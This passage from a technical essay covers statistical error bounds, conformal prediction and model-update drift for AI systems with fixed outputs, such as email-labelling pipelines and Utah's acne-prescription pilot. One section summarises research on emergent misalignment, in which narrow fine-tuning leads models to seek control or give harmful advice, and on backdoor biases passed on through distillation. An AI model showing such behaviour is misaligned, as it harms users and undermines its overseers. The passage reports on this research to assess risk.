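The list can't ensure that a permitted cream suits the patient, who may be allergic to it, or that the problem is acne. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the app calculates a severity score and that severe or complex cases go to a doctor. This fallback works only if the system recognises such cases. If it mistakes an early skin cancer for a pimple, most of the harm comes from the patient not making an appointment with a doctor.

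The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also sets narrow legal limits. The company may provide only the services in its filed proposal, for twelve months, and every party must sign any change to the proposal. The company's terms of service may not exclude its liability for physical or medical harm from the AI's output. The agreement is not a state endorsement of the technology, and it waives no federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor whom ASCO AI in Oncology interviewed, asks whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review. UpDoc's insulin product, which does use a language model, has already been through that review.

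Evidence that the system chooses well has to come from outside the list of actions. Nolla reports that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. That figure would be weaker evidence if the clinicians saw each recommendation before forming their own view. A disagreement may also be trivial, as when two creams work equally well.

Physician review covers part of what the list leaves open, and Utah reduces that review in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The list of treatments protects patients equally in all three stages, but a physician can stop a bad choice before it reaches the patient only in the first.

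Moving from the first stage to the second therefore relies on what 100 cases can reveal. A serious error that affects one patient in 200 has a 61% chance of not occurring in those cases. It has a 92% chance of occurring at least once in the next 500, but the patient will already have the prescription by the time a physician reviews the case.

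## Error bounds for deployments with a finite set of outputs

Ordinary statistics can be used to work out how much 100 or 500 error-free cases show. A fixed set of outputs makes those statistics easy to apply, because code can compare each output with the correct one and count the mismatches.

Free text has no such count. To set error limits for open-ended question answering in *SAFER*, Wang, Fan and Wang (2025) had to choose a function that rates how well an answer matches a reference answer, and a cut-off above which it counts as right. A different choice can give a different error rate for the same answers. They also had to allow for questions that the model never gets right, however many answers it generates.

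The shop avoids both problems. A clerk records the right label for each test email once, and code can then score any model or prompt against it. The clerks still need a written rule for emails that fit two labels, such as one about a kettle that arrived both late and cracked. Their own error rate also has to be lower than the one claimed for the model. If they mislabel one email in 200, their test can hardly support a claimed error rate of 0.1%.

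### From a count of errors to a bound

Suppose the shop picks *n* emails at random and the pipeline gets *k* of them wrong. If each email independently has a probability *p* of an error, the chance of *k* errors or fewer is

P(*K* ≤ *k*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where the sum runs from *i* = 0 to *k*, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* emails from *n*. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the largest *p* that keeps this chance at 5% or more. A pipeline with a higher error rate would do this well less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound.

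If the pipeline makes no errors, only the first term remains, and the bound is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

| Emails checked, all correct | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 149 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

For example, if physicians found no serious errors among the 500 patients in the second stage of Utah's acne pilot, that would support a serious error rate below about 0.6%.

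A list of five labels makes each email quicker to check, but it doesn't reduce the number of emails the shop has to check. At a minute each, 3,000 emails take a clerk 50 hours and 30,000 take 500. The shop can't realistically show by sampling that the pipeline almost never files a report of an electric shock under "return".

Its own standard of 98% is feasible to test. To pass, the pipeline has to get all of 149 emails right, or make at most 12 errors in 1,000. A pipeline with a true error rate of 1.5% meets the standard, but it would pass the 1,000-email test only about a quarter of the time. With 5,000 emails, the limit is 83 errors, and the same pipeline would pass about 84% of the time.

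The bound also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose the 3,000 emails consist of 300 batches of ten nearly identical complaints, and the pipeline gets each batch either all right or all wrong. The emails then count as only 300 independent ones, and the bound when no errors are found is 1% instead of 0.1%.

### Fields and whole records

Benchmarks often report accuracy per field, but a deployment may act on whole records. If errors in different fields are independent, the share of fully correct records is the product of the field accuracies. With twelve fields at 99% each, that is 0.99¹², or about 89%. To get 99% of records fully right, each field would need 99.92% accuracy.

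Errors within a record are rarely independent. A model that confuses two orders may get the number, the date and the amount wrong together. For a given field accuracy, this clustering raises the share of fully correct records, because the errors fall on fewer records. With twelve fields, each 99% accurate, that share ranges from 88% if no record has more than one error to 99% if errors in all fields always coincide. Independent errors would give about 89%, which is close to the worst case.

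Field accuracies alone can't determine where a pipeline's record accuracy falls between 88% and 99%. The clerks should count wrong records, and the binomial bound then applies to records as it does to labels.

### Split conformal prediction on five labels

A bound on the overall error rate doesn't show which emails are doubtful. Conformal prediction gives each email a set of labels instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set includes the right label. The split version takes a model as it is and uses a separate sample of checked cases, the calibration set. With 999 calibration emails and a target miss rate of 5%, it works as follows:

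1. For each calibration email, the model gives each of the five labels a probability.
2. Software gives the email a score, which is 1 minus the probability of its right label. A high score means that the model considered the right label unlikely.
3. The software sorts the scores and finds the one in position ⌈(*m* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, where *m* is the number of calibration emails, *α* is the target miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Here the position is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950, so the 950th smallest score is the threshold.
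4. For a new email, the set contains every label for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the 950th smallest score is 0.80. Each set then contains every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives "damaged item" 40%, "late delivery" 30% and every other label less than 20% for the kettle that arrived late and cracked, the set contains only the first two labels.

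The proof needs only exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the cases carries no information. If the score of the new email's right label, which the shop doesn't know yet, is ranked with the 999 others, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, ignoring ties. The set contains the right label exactly when the rank is 950 or lower, which has a probability of 95%.

This argument does not require a good model. A model that gave every label a probability of 20% for every email would also meet the target, because its sets would always contain all five labels.

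### What the 95% covers

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the guarantee as marginal, meaning it holds on average over calibration cases and new cases. A threshold from a single sample of 999 emails will usually cover about 94% to 96% of new emails.

Overall coverage can be high even when coverage for one group is low. Suppose nine in ten emails are in fluent English, and the sets contain the right label for 97% of those and 77% of the rest. Overall coverage is still 95%. The shop could calibrate separately for each group, but it would then need checked emails from every group.

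The guarantee also does not limit errors among the emails that the shop handles automatically. Suppose the software acts whenever the set has a single label, which happens for 60% of emails. The misses make up 5% of all emails and could all fall within that 60%, which would make the error rate there 8.3%.

### Passing doubtful emails to a person

Selective classification limits exactly those errors. The pipeline acts only when a risk score *r*(*x*), such as 1 minus the top label's probability, is no higher than a threshold *τ*, and it passes all other emails to a clerk. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, define the selective risk as

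*R*(*τ*) = P(*ŷ*(*x*) ≠ *y* | *r*(*x*) ≤ *τ*)

where *ŷ*(*x*) is the predicted label and *y* the right one. It is the error rate among the cases that the system answers.

They choose the threshold by splitting the checked cases in two. They use one half to list candidate thresholds from strict to lenient, then test these in order on the other half. A threshold is accepted if the Clopper–Pearson bound on its selective risk is below the target, and testing stops at the first failure. The fixed order matters because someone who tried twenty thresholds and kept the best could easily certify one by luck.

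Suppose that at one threshold the pipeline answers 800 of 1,000 test emails and gets 8 of them wrong. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1.8%, so the shop can claim at least 98% accuracy on the emails that the pipeline answers. Clerks handle the other 20%, or about 600 emails in a week with 3,000. Such a claim has to include the share answered, because a pipeline that passes every email to a clerk makes no errors.

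The guarantees for the conformal set and the certified threshold both assume exchangeability. If new emails differ in distribution from the checked ones, or the model scores them differently, neither guarantee holds.

### How far coverage falls when conditions change

Lin and colleagues (first posted in October 2025) measured how a change of subject affects coverage. They calibrated 16 open models on one subject from the MMLU test and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects, with a target coverage of 90%. Every model had pairs with coverage well below the target, and several models fell short on more than half of the pairs. Most of the models are old, but the assumption applies to newer ones too.

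Their remedy gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new subject. This raised every model's median coverage but made the sets modestly larger. The remedy needs only a batch of questions from the new subject, which the shop's inbox would supply, and no checked answers. The remaining shortfall in coverage depends on how differently the model scores right answers in the two subjects, which nobody can measure without checked answers from the new one.

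In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (October 2026), Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the questions the same and varied only the temperature and quantization of eight small models. Quantization stores a model's numbers with less precision to save memory. They fixed one deployment setting, with four-bit numbers and a temperature of 0.5, and calibrated with each of twelve settings in turn. The table gives coverage averaged over the models, again with a target of 90%.

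| Test | Same setting | Different setting, average | Different setting, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On a fourth test, of commands for a phone, coverage usually stayed within a few points of the target. The loss in coverage also varied between models, and some mismatches raised coverage, so a deployer can't apply a standard correction.

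Changing the temperature alone can do this. Suppose the model gives "damaged item" 60%, the right label "late delivery" 25%, and each of the others 5%. With the 20% cut-off from above, the set contains the right label. At half the temperature, "late delivery" drops to about 15% and leaves the set. "Damaged item" still ranks first, so a shop that looked only at the top label would notice no change.

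Doula and Mühlhäuser restored the target in nearly all cases by calibrating for every setting and using the most lenient threshold, which made the sets larger. A deployer who knows the setting and keeps it fixed doesn't need to do this.

Coverage can also fall when other text is added to the prompt. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated models that answered questions alone, then added a made-up conversation in which other agents all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to roughly 75%. It fell to about 50% for a group of questions on which the models were unsure but usually covered the right answer. Coverage did not fall this way when the other agents' answers were mixed or correct.

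An attacker who targets only doubtful cases can therefore do a lot of damage while barely changing the overall average. The shop's model doesn't consult other agents, but a forwarded email thread may contain several people's confident but mistaken views of what went wrong. Hu and Su didn't test that situation, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

### Certified abstention under shift

SHIFT-JEV is designed to keep selective classification reliable when conditions change. It learns a risk score from several signs of uncertainty, certifies a threshold for each known type of input, and switches to a stricter threshold when an input looks unfamiliar or a detector raises an alarm.

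Saeed and colleagues tested it on two models, one with 0.6 billion parameters and one with 4 billion. The nine shifted conditions included unfamiliar subjects, changed label frequencies, requests that fit none of the specific options, and reworded options. With three training runs each, that made 27 tests per model. The table shows how many tests exceeded the 10% target error rate on answered inputs, and the average share of inputs answered.

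| Rule for answering | 0.6B: tests above 10% | 0.6B: answered | 4B: tests above 10% | 4B: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top label's probability, certified threshold | 15 | 43% | 5 | 56% |
| Conformal set with a single label | 14 | 54% | 9 | 74% |
| Learned uncertainty score, certified threshold | 5 | 38% | 3 | 56% |
| Full SHIFT-JEV | 4 | 33% | 6 | 60% |

The learned score helped the smaller model a lot, but the rest of the system added little. Saeed and colleagues report that applying a stricter threshold to unfamiliar inputs hardly changed the results.

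With a target of 5%, the full system never exceeded the limit, but only because it answered none of the shifted inputs with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger. The binomial bound partly explains why it answered so few. The system had only 60 to 350 answered calibration cases for certifying a threshold, so the observed error rate had to be below about 2% to 3% before the bound dropped under 5%. A shop with more checked emails could certify a threshold with a higher observed error rate.

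The other problem is confident error, which more data wouldn't solve. On two unfamiliar tests, the smaller model was wrong in 30% to 60% of the cases where its confidence was in the top 5%. No useful threshold on a confidence score like this can keep errors below 10%. When the researchers removed the right option from the list, the full system still answered about 60% of the time with either model. The shop's label "other" would be a correct answer in that situation, but its model may not choose it.

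Saeed and colleagues state that their certificate covers only known types of input whose calibration and test cases are exchangeable. They offer no guarantee for unseen shifts, where they only count the failures. Certified abstention is therefore a good way to state a claim about emails like those the shop has already checked, but it offers little protection against other kinds of email.

One of their detectors is worth copying. It compares each label's frequency in the latest 50 predictions with its normal frequency, so the shop could run it without any labels from clerks. It caught 95% and 99% of complete changes in label frequency on the two models, after about 36 items on average, while detectors based on confidence caught almost none. Accuracy didn't fall in most of these tests, so an alarm doesn't necessarily mean more errors, but it is a reason to check a fresh sample.

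### Updates by the supplier

Even if customers keep writing the same kinds of email, a supplier can replace the model without notice. The argument from structure to competence holds only if the shop is still running the system it measured. A model update is the most obvious way this condition can fail, because the schema accepts the new model's records exactly as it accepted the old one's.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine use versioned names. Five document a name that customers can pin, meaning that it always refers to the same version. Two list the current version behind each alias, which is a general name that the supplier can redirect to another version. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they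 reach is the one in the published safety tests.

A model's behaviour can change a great deal while its alias stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

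Pinning a version prevents this kind of change but not every kind. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the weights behind a model's name stay fixed, but that changes to the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes larger differences in August and early September 2025, when faults in the serving system degraded Claude's answers. One fault sent up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), fixes were in place by September 12, so a customer who tested only once a quarter could have missed the whole episode.

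Abraham and Bucknall found that one hosting company, Together AI, states the numerical precision at which it runs the open model gpt-oss-120b, while another, Groq, runs the same weights at an undisclosed precision. Given the results on quantization, a conformal threshold set on one host may not hold on the other. Replicate, a third host, labels each deployment with a hash, a code computed from its contents, so a customer can check that the deployment is still the one they tested. Stronger pinning is therefore feasible, though most suppliers don't offer it.

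Changes outside the model can matter as much as changes to it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes a decline in the quality of Anthropic's coding tool to three product changes in March and April 2026, none of which affected the model's weights or the interface that developers use.

### Pinning a version and testing again

A pinned version eventually expires. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, according to its *Model deprecations* page. OpenAI plans to shut down several pinned GPT-5 versions on December 10, 2026, according to a notice that a customer quotes in *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. One of these versions, from August 2025, will have lasted 16 months. At 3,000 emails a week, the shop would need ten weeks to collect the 30,000 fresh emails for a claim of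 0.01%, longer than Anthropic's minimum notice.

Fortunately, the shop can reuse checked emails. Because the right labels don't depend on the model, it can run the whole collection through a new version in an hour or so and let code count the errors. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on two sets, a permanent one that shows what the update changed and a fresh one that reflects current conditions. It also defines a measure of drift between versions *t* and *t* + 1:

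*D* = P(*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*))

where *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*, such as answering or passing it to a person. The measure misses a change in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same. The shop's outputs are simple enough to compare in full, which makes *D* a flip rate between versions.

This gives the shop a bound on the new version without new labels. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree, so

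*e*(new) ≤ *e*(old) + *D*

Suppose the old version made 10 errors in 1,000 checked emails, which gives an upper bound of 1.7% on its error rate. The shop then runs 10,000 recent, unchecked emails through both versions and finds 10 disagreements, so the upper bound on *D* is 0.17%. Adding the two bounds puts the new version's error rate below 1.9%, with at least 90% confidence because each bound can fail 5% of the time. The old bound has to apply to current emails, and the shop has to compare the versions before the old one shuts down. If the versions disagree more often, clerks can check just the disagreements.

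An overall figure can hide a problem in one kind of email. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes grouping tests by risk and blocking an update if any group falls below its own limit. The shop might have separate groups for dangerous products, missing order numbers and emails about two orders. In a small trial with 25 programming prompts and seven Claude models, results on authentication and database tasks stayed stable between versions, while results on JSON tasks often changed. One function passed every test on one day and failed a test the next. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li suspect a silent change, but with three to five runs per prompt, ordinary randomness could also explain it.

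Blocking an update works only with a pinned version. With an alias, the new model is already answering customers when the tests begin.

Between updates, the shop can rerun a few hundred stored emails every night and have a clerk check 100 fresh ones every week. Suppose the normal error rate is 1% and four or more errors in the weekly sample raise an alarm. The shop would then get a false alarm about one week in 55. If the error rate jumped to 5%, the chance of an alarm in the first week would be about 74%. If it rose only to 2.5%, that chance would be about 24%, so the shop might fall short of its 98% claim for a month before it noticed.

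The two checks also help locate the cause. If the stored emails get different labels than before, something has changed in the model, the prompt or the serving system. If they get the same labels while errors on fresh emails increase, the incoming emails have probably changed, and going back to an older model won't help.

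## A general model behind a narrow interface compared with a small trained classifier

One objection is that limiting a general model's output to five labels does not make the model itself narrow. Whichever version the shop runs, the model can also write poems and discuss tax law, and anything it learned for those purposes may affect how it labels an email about a kettle. On this view, a shop that wants a narrow system should train a small classifier that can only label its emails.

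### Three ways to fill the role

The shop currently prompts a general model, but it could instead fine-tune one on emails that clerks have labelled. LoRA, a common method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small adapter that modifies their effect.

The third option is a small classifier. The simplest kind, logistic regression on word counts, gives each word a weight for each label, adds up the weights of the words in an email and picks the label with the highest total. A larger kind starts from an encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa, which is a network trained on general text to turn sentences into numbers. The encoder is then trained further to predict the shop's labels.

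| | Prompted general model | Fine-tuned general model | Small trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Usually undisclosed | The shop knows its own examples but usually not the earlier data | The shop knows every labelled email; an encoder also has earlier general training |
| Causes of error | Prompt wording, label order, instructions in the email, anything from training | The same, plus side effects of the new examples | Wrong or scarce labels, misleading words |
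| Freezing the weights | Possible if the shop can download them | Possible if the shop can download them | Yes |
| Unusual emails | Often understood | Depends on how much general ability survives | Labelled by whatever looks familiar |

The shop can freeze a model's weights if it holds the file, whatever the model's size. For example, it could download an open general model and keep it unchanged for years.

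A new kind of product, which researchers call a typed decision model, falls between these two approaches. One example is Jev, which TypeSafe announced on September 15, 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*. Jev takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option without writing anything. From outside, it looks like a classifier, but Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, note that TypeSafe does not disclose which model Jev builds on and points the name "jev-latest" to new versions without notice. Several open equivalents are general language models with an adapter, so the objection applies to them too.

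### Accuracy, cost and the price of labels

Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared three fine-tuned encoders with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four public tests. The scores are macro-F1, which combines misses and false alarms and weights every category equally. Costs are per million requests.

| Test | Training examples | Best encoder | Best prompted model | Encoder cost | Prompted cost |
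|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 | $12–33 | $843–2,120 |
| Short film phrases | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 | $5–8 | $192–600 |
| News topics | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 | $6–10 | $276–1,272 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 560,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 | $7–11 | $463–2,702 |

Newer general models would probably score higher, and the encoders had far more labelled examples than a shop could collect. The cost gap is also small in dollars at the shop's volume. Labelling 3,000 emails a week takes 156,000 requests a year. At the film-review prices without examples in the prompt, those requests would cost between $131 and $183 with a general model and at most $5 with an encoder, assuming the encoder's server is always busy. A clerk who labels one email a minute would need about 42 hours to produce 2,500 training examples, and that time would cost more than several years of requests to the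 general model.

The number of examples a trained model needs varies widely. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, measured how many examples two models needed to beat Jev, which had none. They trained DeBERTa, a large encoder, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a general model with four billion parameters.

| Task | Categories | Labels DeBERTa needed | Labels Qwen needed |
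|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial sentiment | 3 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| Type of question | 6 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| Home-assistant requests | 64 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
| General assistant requests | 150 | Not reached with 14,939 | 500–2,500, by a narrow margin |

The fine-tuned general model needed the fewest labels, presumably because it could already handle most of the language in the task. With only 100 labels, DeBERTa was 76 points behind Jev on the 150 categories, 50 of which had no training example. The shop has only five categories, but it cannot use the same checked emails for both training and testing, so its clerks would have to label more emails to train a classifier.

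### Rare emails in a real inbox

*Measure Before You Train* (Lucca, 2026) describes the closest match to the shop's task, a test on 231 emails in Italian and English from one person's inbox, sorted into six types. Always choosing the most common type would have been right 57% of the time. Logistic regression, trained on fewer than 200 emails at a time, averaged 77% and took less than a millisecond per email. The best prompted model, Gemma 4 26B, got 74%, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

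The classifier did especially well on the type "other", which consisted mostly of the owner's own messages. It could learn the owner's address from examples. None of the untrained models handled this type well. But the classifier never chose the two rarest types, offers and spam. Together these made up only 8 of the 231 emails, so missing them lowered its accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points.

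Lucca also turned the labels into actions. Of 68 emails that needed a reply or a task, the classifier led the system to ignore 12 and Gemma only 3. Gemma, however, created 24 tasks, 19 of them useless, while the classifier created 7, of which 2 were useless. To compare such different errors, Lucca gave each a price:

*L* = *c* *m* + *t* + 0.5 *d* + *n*

Here *m* is the number of important emails ignored, *t* the useless tasks, *d* the useless drafts and *n* the unimportant emails left in the inbox. The owner chooses *c*, the weight given to missing an important email. With *c* at 10, the weighted error total was 129.5 for the classifier and 99.5 for Gemma. Making the classifier less likely to dismiss an email cut the important emails ignored from 12 to 7 and its total to 109.5, but raised the number of unimportant emails left in the inbox from 4 to 33. One of the two versions of the classifier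 had the lowest total when *c* was below about 7.5, and Gemma had the lowest when it was higher.

None of the cost differences among the leading systems was statistically significant. The count of ignored emails also depends on one person's judgment of which emails needed a reply, and two annotators who hadn't seen the reference labels barely agreed with that judgment. The pattern is still worth taking seriously. A shop might receive five reports of electric shocks a year, too few for a small classifier to learn from. A general model can connect "the plug melted" with danger even if none of the shop's customers has ever written it.

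The difference is starker when a customer writes in a language missing from the classifier's training data. A general model can usually read an email in Polish, but a word-count classifier trained on the shop's English emails will have weights for hardly any of the words. It gives the same label to every email with no known words, whatever the email is about.

Encoders work better than word counts, but they also depend on their training examples. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned RoBERTa matched or beat specialised detectors of machine-written text on the benchmark it was trained on, but did worse on other topics and on text from other generators. Training on several benchmarks helped, but its scores on an unseen benchmark stayed far below those on familiar data.

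A change in how often each label occurs matters less. Iqbal and colleagues resampled their test sets to imitate, for example, a jump in complaints after a service outage. Averaged over 2,000 moderate changes, the gap between Jev's confidence and its accuracy grew by at most one percentage point more than DeBERTa's. The simulations used the same texts and always included the right answer among the options, so they did not test new kinds of email.

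### An encoder that accepts new labels

Adding "missing item" to a prompt takes a minute, whereas a conventional classifier needs labelled examples and retraining. Maheshwari and Raina (2026), in *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification*, tried to combine a small model with that flexibility. In their January 2026 design, one network turns the text into a list of numbers, and an encoder processes this list together with one list for each label. It returns a vector **e**₀ for the text and a vector **e**ₖ for label *k*. The label's score is

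*s*ₖ = **e**₀ · **e**ₖ

and the usual exponential formula turns the scores into probabilities. The encoder receives no information about position, so reordering the labels cannot change any label's score. A prompted model needs repeated requests and averaging to come close to this property.

The encoder got between 38% and 85% right on four collections with label sets it had not trained on. A prompted Llama model with one billion parameters got between 13% and 63%. After fine-tuning, the same Llama model beat the encoder on all four, with 48% to 88%, but each pass through the training data took more than 160 times as long. The comparison did not include larger general models. The experiments used only one-token labels that have meaning on their own, so it is unclear how well the encoder would handle "other", whose meaning depends on the rest of the list.

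### What a distilled classifier inherits

The shop could avoid most of the labelling work by having its general model label old emails and training a small classifier on those labels. Engineers call this distillation, with the large model as teacher and the small one as student. The student has fewer abilities than its teacher, but the teacher's mistakes become part of its training data. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) points out that the standard method, which trains the student to match the teacher's outputs, passes on the teacher's systematic errors.

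In particle physics, *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compared student models, distilled from a teacher to classify sprays of particles, with identical models trained without a teacher. In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of the teacher's mistakes. But it made far fewer mistakes on the background cases that the teacher had correctly rejected, so distillation can still be worthwhile overall.

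The student may not match its teacher on unusual inputs. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that students mostly agreed with their teachers on familiar data but often diverged on unfamiliar data, and could amplify a bias that the teacher had only partly lost. If the general model does well on odd emails, that is therefore only weak evidence that a classifier distilled from it will too. The shop has to test the student directly against labels from clerks, because testing it against the teacher's labels would count every inherited mistake as correct.

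Tampered training data can also plant hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour only on certain inputs. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) found that planted biases can pass from a teacher model to its student.

### Broad effects of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a general model on one task can also change how it behaves on others. Betley and colleagues found an extreme case, called emergent misalignment. As *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) summarises it, training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code can make a model behave badly on unrelated tasks. In that paper's own experiment, fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

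The broad effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the code alone is not the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses one possible explanation, which is that bad examples without an innocent purpose are evidence about the kind of author who would write them, and training shifts the model towards imitating that author everywhere.

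The same paper located a small set of directions in the model's internal numbers that existed before any fine-tuning. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut the misaligned share from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers in up to 45.4% of cases. This is good evidence for the objection to general models, because narrow training only had to activate a harmful tendency that was already in the model, and logistic regression on word counts contains no comparable tendency.

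Other follow-up studies suggest the effect is widespread but irregular. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how much they contributed to the misbehaviour. Three of the top five positions recurred in every fine-tuned model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage varied from question to question. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to give harmful recommendations. It also says that researchers still disagree about why such narrow data has such broad effects.

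Correctly labelled emails about kettles are very different from insecure code, and the security-course result suggests that ordinary examples carry much less risk. A shop would have more reason to worry if its clerks had routinely mislabelled valid complaints, though it is not known whether such labels could trigger the effect.

The five-label field and the containment guarantee on refunds also limit what a hostile model could do, although it could still choose the wrong label.

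Harmless training can also make a model worse at some tasks. Nimble-9B is an open decision model that differs from the general model Qwen3.5-9B only by an adapter trained on 2,676 synthetic examples. Iqbal and colleagues found that the adapter made the model's confidence more accurate on two sets of assistant requests but lowered its macro-F1 on financial sentiment by 12 points. Nimble labelled 285 of 565 neutral sentences as positive, compared with 159 for the original model. The loss remained when they changed the prompt format and the numerical precision. For a labelling job, an ordinary side effect like this seems more likely than emergent misalignment and much easier to find.

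### Why a second language model is a weak check

If the shop distrusts one model, it could ask a second to label the same emails and send disagreements to a clerk. This works well if the models make different mistakes. If each has the error rate *e* and their errors have the correlation *ρ*, the chance that both are wrong is

*e*² + *ρ* *e* (1 − *e*)

With independent errors *ρ* is zero, so two models that are each wrong on 2% of emails would both be wrong on only 0.04%.

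*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how correlated models' errors were when they judged which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, the shop's two models would both be wrong on about 1.1% of emails, and the second would be wrong on 57% of the emails the first got wrong. With five labels, the models would still disagree on some of the emails they both got wrong, because they might choose different wrong labels.

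More models help less than their number suggests. Hossain and colleagues estimate that *n* judges carry as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) *ρ*)

independent ones. Ten judges built from five open models had an average correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5. The three frontier models were worth 1.4.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) had already found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reported higher correlations between models from the same developer, which suggests choosing a second model from a different developer. That may no longer help much, since Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between frontier models from different companies (0.42) as among Google's own (0.40). The correlation between a frontier model and a weaker open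 one was only 0.07.

A model with a classifier-like interface can still make the same errors as general language models. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared Jev, a decision model, with three language models that graded texts against written criteria. The language models cost at least 16 times as much, but on Jev's most confident errors, 96% of their verdicts matched Jev's, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Some of these may not be real errors, because human raters had often disagreed about the same items. Perplexity's Decider, another decision model, showed a similar pattern. Its developers have disclosed its training data, and their code uses an OpenAI model to label some of it. Errors could spread between companies this way. Jev's training data are undisclosed.

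Shared errors also limit a cheaper arrangement in which a small model answers most emails and passes the doubtful ones to a larger model. Rafe and Das show that the accuracy of the pair is

*A* = *A*₁ + *q* Δ

where *A*₁ is the small model's accuracy alone, *q* the share it passes on and Δ the larger model's advantage on that share. If the small model is right on 95% of all emails, passes on 20%, and the larger one is 10 points better on those, the pair reaches 97%. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, adding one of the faster, cheaper language models behind Jev gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with a threshold chosen in hindsight.

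A word-count classifier trained on clerks' labels may therefore be the best check on the general model. Lucca's two leading systems had visibly different weaknesses, although nobody has measured how much such a classifier's errors overlap with a language model's on a shop's emails. A classifier distilled from the general model would be a poor choice because it would have learned some of the mistakes it was supposed to catch.

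### What a random sample of emails would reveal

The shop's claim is about how often its labels are right, and a general model can meet that standard as well as a small classifier can. The objection is still correct that a five-label schema does not make a general model narrow. With a general model, the shop loses a short list of possible causes of error, which matters most for failures that testing is unlikely to find.

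| Failure | Most likely in | Would the sample reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing two common labels | Any of the three | Yes |
| Lower accuracy on common emails after fine-tuning | Fine-tuned general model | Yes |
| Never choosing a rare label | Small classifier | Only if clerks count errors for each label |
| Misreading a new language or product | Small classifier | Only if the sample happens to include some |
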